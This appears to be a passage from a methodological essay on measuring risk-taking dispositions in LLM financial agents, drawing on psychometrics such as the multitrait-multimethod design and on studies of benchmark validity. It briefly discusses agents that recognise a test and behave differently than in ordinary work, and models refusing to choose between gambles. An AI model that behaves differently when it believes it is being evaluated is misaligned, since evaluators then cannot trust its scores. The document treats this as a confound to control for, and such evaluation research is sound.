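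Fund A is riskier than savings but pays more on average, so the choice between them depends on how much risk the charity wants. Fund B pays less on average than either, and its returns vary more. An agent that puts money in Fund B takes *unrewarded risk*, meaning that it accepts a lower average return and a wider spread than another option offered, when its instructions give it no reason to. A treasurer could dispute this definition without reading any code, which Wallach and colleagues see as one benefit of settling the definition first. Every bet on the slot machine was both risky and unfavourable, so that test could not separate a taste for risk from a bad choice.

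The first indicator is the share of the reserve in Fund B. The second measures how the agent responds to losses. It compares two cases in which the balance is $10,000, one where it has fallen from $11,000 and one where it has risen from $9,000, and subtracts the share in Fund B after the rise from the share after the fall. Because the balance is the same in both cases, the difference can't be due to the agent having less money. A smaller balance can by itself raise the bet-to-balance ratio, which is why Lee and colleagues describe their own measure as risk exposure after a loss and not as pure escalation. The third indicator is how often the agent keeps investing after the reserve has fallen below a limit the charity set.

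### Ruling out other explanations

Each row of this table gives a reason why an agent might score badly without any general tendency to take unrewarded risks.

| Rival explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is following an instruction | Run it with no target, with a profit target, and with an order to protect the reserve | Money goes into Fund B only when there is a target |
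| The scoring formula produces the result | Score simple scripts before scoring any model | A script with no memory gets the same scores |
| The agent favours a position in the list | Use all six orders of the options equally often | The share in Fund B depends on where it appears |
| The agent treats past returns as information | State that quarters are independent, and ask for the odds in a separate session | Its estimate of the odds changes with the history |
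| The agent recognises a test | Offer the same choice in an obvious quiz and in the middle of ordinary bookkeeping | It behaves differently in the two settings |

The fourth explanation, which is easy to overlook, is that the model inferred a whole context from a small cue, as Lin (2026) warns in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. A model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 may assume that competitors' prices have risen too. Similarly, an agent that sees a loss may conclude that the market is falling, and its next decision may reflect that belief more than its attitude to losing.

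Sühr and colleagues note that researchers once took plausible-looking saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image a neural network relies on, as evidence that the maps explained the network. Similar maps then turned up for networks with random weights. Behavioural scores need the same check, and simple scripts can serve as the negative control. A script that bet a constant amount reproduced the Irrationality Index's correlation with bankruptcy.

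No experiment can guarantee that the agent won't recognise the bookkeeping as a test. If the agent behaved differently in the quiz and the bookkeeping, that would show that its behaviour depends on the setting or on whether it recognises a test. If it behaved the same way in both, it might have recognised both as tests.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, have already carried out part of this programme, though without using clinical terms. They had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens, repeated each choice 50 times, and estimated the guaranteed amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. They also changed the order and format of the options, and tested 37 rewordings with the same content and 31 versions with an extra sentence, such as a warning that a financial adviser would review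 the answer.

Reversing the options made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. For Claude Opus 5, it moved the estimate by 0.95 tokens, and showing the guaranteed amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of the four. Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as the most stable, but their figures measure variation, so higher values mean less stability.

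Newer models were generally steadier and closer to risk-neutral, which Mikaelson and colleagues attribute to the models calculating expected value. An obvious lottery is therefore a weak test of current models, since a good result may show only that they can do this calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that lottery answers may not predict what an agent does in a longer task. They also count Claude Opus 5.5's frequent refusals to choose as extreme risk aversion. For a financial agent, it would be safer to treat a refusal as missing data, because an agent that won't answer a question about a gamble may still invest badly when investing is its job.

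### Many prompts and an unseen task

Fifty runs of one prompt are not 50 independent observations. For *n* prompts with *m* runs each, the effective number of observations is

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between prompts. If *ρ* is 0.5, ten prompts with 50 runs each are worth about 20 independent observations. One hundred prompts with five runs each are worth about 167, for the same 500 runs.

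The financial test has three sets of instructions, six orders, two histories and two settings. With 20 wordings, that makes 1,440 combinations. Running each once would take fewer runs than the 1,600 games Lee and colleagues ran for each model under each betting rule.

Evaluations should also vary the tasks. If models' rankings change from task to task more than the models differ overall, an evaluator can describe how each model behaves in each task but cannot report a general disposition.

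The last step is to check whether the test predicts behaviour on a task that nobody used while building it. For example, the agent might manage an advertising budget in which one campaign costs more than it brings in. Before running this task, the evaluator uses the models' scores on the task with the charity's reserve to predict which models will keep funding the campaign after bad weeks, and writes the prediction down. The prediction should be more accurate than one based only on the models' general ability.

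There is some evidence that risk-taking carries over between tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models steer a drone, triage patients and invest money. The models rated the danger before choosing an action, so the researchers could separate each model's estimate of the danger from how much danger it accepted. Five of the six ranked in the same order of boldness on all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

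Chance is a poor explanation for this. Five models would rank in the same order on all three tasks by chance about once in 14,400 tries, or at most once in 2,400 if the researchers could have left out any one of the six. But each task ended with a choice among five ordered actions, so a model that leaned toward one end of the list could keep its rank without having a consistent attitude to risk.

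### The multitrait-multimethod design

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a design that can separate these possibilities. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that test scores reflect both the trait being measured and the method of measuring it. In one study they reanalysed, classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so the ratings reflected the method more than the trait.

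Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. They set four conditions:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially.
- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
- They should also be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
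- The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whatever the method.

For the financial agent, the two traits could be unrewarded risk-taking and response to losses, and the two methods could be a multiple-choice quiz and the bookkeeping task. The correlations in this table are invented to show three possible outcomes across a group of models.

| Pair of measures | Two distinct traits | Mostly method | One general trait |
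|---|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded risk, quiz and bookkeeping | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Response to losses, quiz and bookkeeping | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Unrewarded risk and response to losses, both in the quiz | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Unrewarded risk and response to losses, both in bookkeeping | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Unrewarded risk in the quiz, response to losses in bookkeeping | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
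| Response to losses in the quiz, unrewarded risk in bookkeeping | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The first outcome would support reporting the two scores separately. The second would refute both constructs, because the scores would mainly reflect the format. Only the third would support adding the scores into one measure of a general tendency, but the evaluator should still check that the total predicts the advertising task better than either score alone. The fourth condition needs at least three traits, so a full study would also include limit breaches.

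These standards are demanding. Campbell and Fiske thought that psychologists' own tests typically failed the third condition. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites a large study in which people's scores on different behavioural risk tasks correlated only weakly. A correlation of 0.60 between the quiz and the bookkeeping would therefore be higher than the correlations between many human risk tasks. The same paper cites a study of language models in which self-report and behaviour agreed weakly within a session and not reliably across sessions. The quiz and the bookkeeping should run in separate sessions so that earlier answers can't make later ones match.

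The design also needs many models. With 25, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.80, which is too wide to tell the first outcome from several others. With 50, the interval narrows to about 0.39 to 0.75, but this assumes the models are independent, and models from the same developer aren't fully independent. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) improves on the original method by correcting for measurement error and testing each condition statistically. It demonstrates this on 18,047 students, a sample size that no study of distinct language models could match.

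Marsh and colleagues also argue that a method can be interesting in its own right. If an agent is careful in a quiz but careless in bookkeeping, the charity should care about the bookkeeping, even though the difference counts as a method effect in the table.

### The same problem in AI benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias, often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. The benchmarks' scoring methods predicted their agreement with one another better than what they were meant to measure did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138, respectively).

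BBQ, a widely used bias test, asks about situations in which the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that names the man as the strong one may be biased or may reason badly. The test's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

Low agreement among a test's items doesn't always mean that the test is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds five signs of health that need not correlate. But the weights in a composite score need to be justified, including the implicit weights in a simple average. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so averaging over all the questions makes law count almost six times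 as much as chemistry.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 61% treated what they measured as a combination of several parts, which the paper recommends measuring separately. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

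The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out most of the tests that AI companies run on their own models. The 2026 version of the slot-machine study is more careful than most of the benchmarks the review does cover, because it has separate indicators, uncertainty intervals and a control for the maximum bet, but its weak point is the name used for its findings.

### Three ways to build an instrument

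Researchers who agree that human tests don't transfer automatically disagree about what should replace them.

| Approach | What it offers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build tests specifically for AI | Definitions that fit what models do | No established theory, and no agreed population of models |
| Adapt human instruments and validate them fully | A possible comparison with people | A long series of studies that may end in failure |
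| Derive traits from models' own responses | Traits that don't depend on human categories | Many models and responses, for traits that may not predict conduct |

Sühr and colleagues favour the first, partly because studies that give human tests to models are rarely designed in a way that could produce a negative result. On a five-point personality scale, average human scores in one sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that gave the same middling answer to every question would look human. A score outside that range wouldn't count as a negative result either, since researchers could say that the model had a different personality.

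They acknowledge that their own proposal is incomplete, because models are difficult to sample and nobody has settled which traits are worth measuring in them. The test of unrewarded risk largely avoids these problems because it makes a narrow claim about particular agents. It would face them if the aim were to establish norms for AI models in general.

Lin would keep the theory developed for humans but rebuild the instrument, and would require more evidence for more ambitious claims. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts mainly has to show that the model agrees with human coders. Attributing a disposition to the model requires expert review of the items, repeated runs, equivalent wordings, an analysis of how the items vary together, and correlations with related and unrelated measures. Comparing the model directly with people also requires measurement invariance.

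Adaptation also changes the instrument a great deal. Lin advises against reusing well-known items word for word, because models may have seen them in training, and would remove items that presuppose a body or a life history. Five of the nine PGSI items have no clear counterpart in an agent, so an adapted PGSI would be largely a new test, and the old cut-offs could not be assumed to apply. Lin, too, would not treat a poor factor structure as proof that the trait is absent. But this lets researchers explain away any failure, so they should state in advance what result would make them give up the claim that the trait is present.

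Contreras took the third approach, starting with 12 tendencies that earlier research had found to vary between models. Contreras looked for groups of answers that varied together in half of each model's runs, then checked those groups in the other half. This reduced 240 direct questions to 100, in five groups. Leaving out one developer at a time showed that one group, verbosity, depended heavily on OpenAI's four models.

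Those steps produced reliable scales that barely predicted behaviour. The raters who exposed the problem earned $2.50 per session, so paying 151 of them would have cost less than $400 if each took part once. External checks can therefore be a small part of the cost of a questionnaire. Although Contreras's questions were about conduct, the five traits came from what models wrote about themselves. The result suggests that researchers would do better to start from behaviour, for example by looking for patterns in logs of a financial agent's decisions.

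The first approach is best for the charity, combined with Lin's checks on wording and format and Contreras's comparison with behaviour outside the test. The charity doesn't need to compare models with people, which is the only purpose that would justify the expense of fully adapting a human screen.

### Keeping or dropping the clinical labels

Evaluators can still use clinical research to identify behaviours and confounds that they could miss if they started only from expected returns. Without it, Lee and colleagues might not have distinguished betting large amounts from raising bets after a loss, or checked whether a model raises its own goals. The confounds include the fact that ordinary gamblers often chase losses within a session, and that whether someone borrows depends partly on who will lend.

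Clinical labels are a problem when researchers apply them to results. "Addiction" suggests an illness inside the model and draws attention away from the people who wrote the prompt and set the limits. In the slot-machine study, adding one sentence about expected value to the prompt nearly eliminated bankruptcy in some models. If a company told an agent to double a client's money and gave it no loss limit, saying that the agent developed a gambling problem would poorly explain any losses.

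Sühr and colleagues fear that describing models in human terms could help companies avoid liability. They cite a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old, in which Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. The example supports their point only partly, because a company can make that argument without claiming that its chatbot has a personality or an illness. The risk is plausible, but they give no case in which a clinical label helped a company avoid responsibility.

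Lin proposes that researchers should normally name the behaviour they measured, such as "higher stakes after losses". They may use an analogue of the human term, such as "chasing-like", if they can argue that part of the human theory applies. They should use the human term itself only if they have evidence that the measurement is equivalent in people and models.

By this rule, researchers need more than a resemblance between a few betting patterns and diagnostic criteria to justify the term "addiction-like". The "-like" is also easily dropped, as it was in the headlines about "real gambling addiction". Researchers can avoid both problems by using clinical terms to explain where a hypothesis came from and behavioural terms to report the result. The charity would then learn that its agent moved 20% more of the reserve into Fund B after losses than after gains, and could decide whether to set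 a tighter limit or choose another agent.
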